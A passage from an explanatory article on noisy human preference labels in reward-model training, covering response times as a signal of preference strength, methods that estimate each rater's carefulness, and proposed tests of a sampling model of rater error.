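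The improvement is real but small. The test also provides little evidence about error, because the target came from the same people's choices. If they had all misjudged the delays in the same way, the target would have contained the same mistake.

The closest test on preference labels comes from *ResponseRank*, which trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, with four judgments per pair. One version treated each worker's faster choices as stronger preferences. This approach raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7% on simulated drift-diffusion data but performed poorly on the real labels.

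Other measures of preference strength did better than response times. Using agreement among the four workers raised the score on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points. Using workers' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that response times failed because workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision.

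That explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that reading two long answers takes time however strongly a rater ends up preferring one. Either way, the failure shows that total time on a task is a poor measure of how much evidence raters gathered or how clear it was. Raters may still gather evidence before choosing. A fairer test would record when raters finish reading and when they choose, and collect any explanations afterwards.

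### Estimating how careful each rater is

Developers can also look for error in a rater's whole record instead of in single labels. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates each rater's $\beta$ together with the values of the options. Suppose one rater prefers A to B 73% of the time and another 88% of the time. If they agree on how much better A is than B, the second rater's $\beta$ is twice the first's. The data fix only this ratio, because $\beta$ values of 1 and 2 with a gap of 1 between the values of A and B give the same percentages as 0.5 and 1 with a gap of 2.

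Knowing the ratio is enough to prevent some wrong rankings. If the less careful rater compares A with C and the more careful one compares B with C, the scores of A and B depend partly on who judged each answer. Adjusting for each rater's $\beta$ removes that effect. But if raters differ in what they value, a rater with milder preferences will look careless.

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li assume that users who compare a stronger and a weaker model judge some pairs carefully and choose at random, with equal odds, on the rest, like the raters in the earlier analysis of test questions. A user's attentiveness is the share of pairs they judge carefully, and $\mu$ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model's answer. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. Developers then train only on labels from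 the more attentive users.

The method requires outside knowledge of $\mu$, the probability that an attentive user chooses the stronger model's answer. If users choose that answer 60% of the time, they may all be fully attentive with $\mu=0.6$, or only 20% attentive with $\mu=1$. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to find out which is the case. Even then, the method needs a long record for each user. With $\mu=0.6$ and 100 choices, the expected rates for a fully attentive user and one who chooses at random differ by only about two standard errors.

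Both methods assign each rater a single level of care across all pairs, whereas the sampling model predicts that the same rater will be reliable on short, simple answers and unreliable on long or technical ones. Cai and Li's method would score a user who often catches mistakes in the stronger model's fluent answers as less attentive than one who never notices them.

### How to tell sampling from other unequal noise

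If a reward model with a separate noise level for each pair predicted labels better than Bradley–Terry, that would be evidence of unequal noise, but the noise could come from small samples, difficult trade-offs or differences in taste.

Only the sampling model predicts, without fitting a new parameter, how much majorities should grow when raters check more claims. Researchers could fit the model to labels from one group of raters, then test it on labels from a second group randomly assigned to check more claims.

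They would also need to check the recovered scores against something other than more labels of the same kind. When most raters miss a false claim, a reward model predicts new labels best by scoring the flawed answer higher. Horter and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could see that their method improved accuracy. For ordinary chatbot answers, the closest substitute is a set of pairs that expert raters have checked in full.
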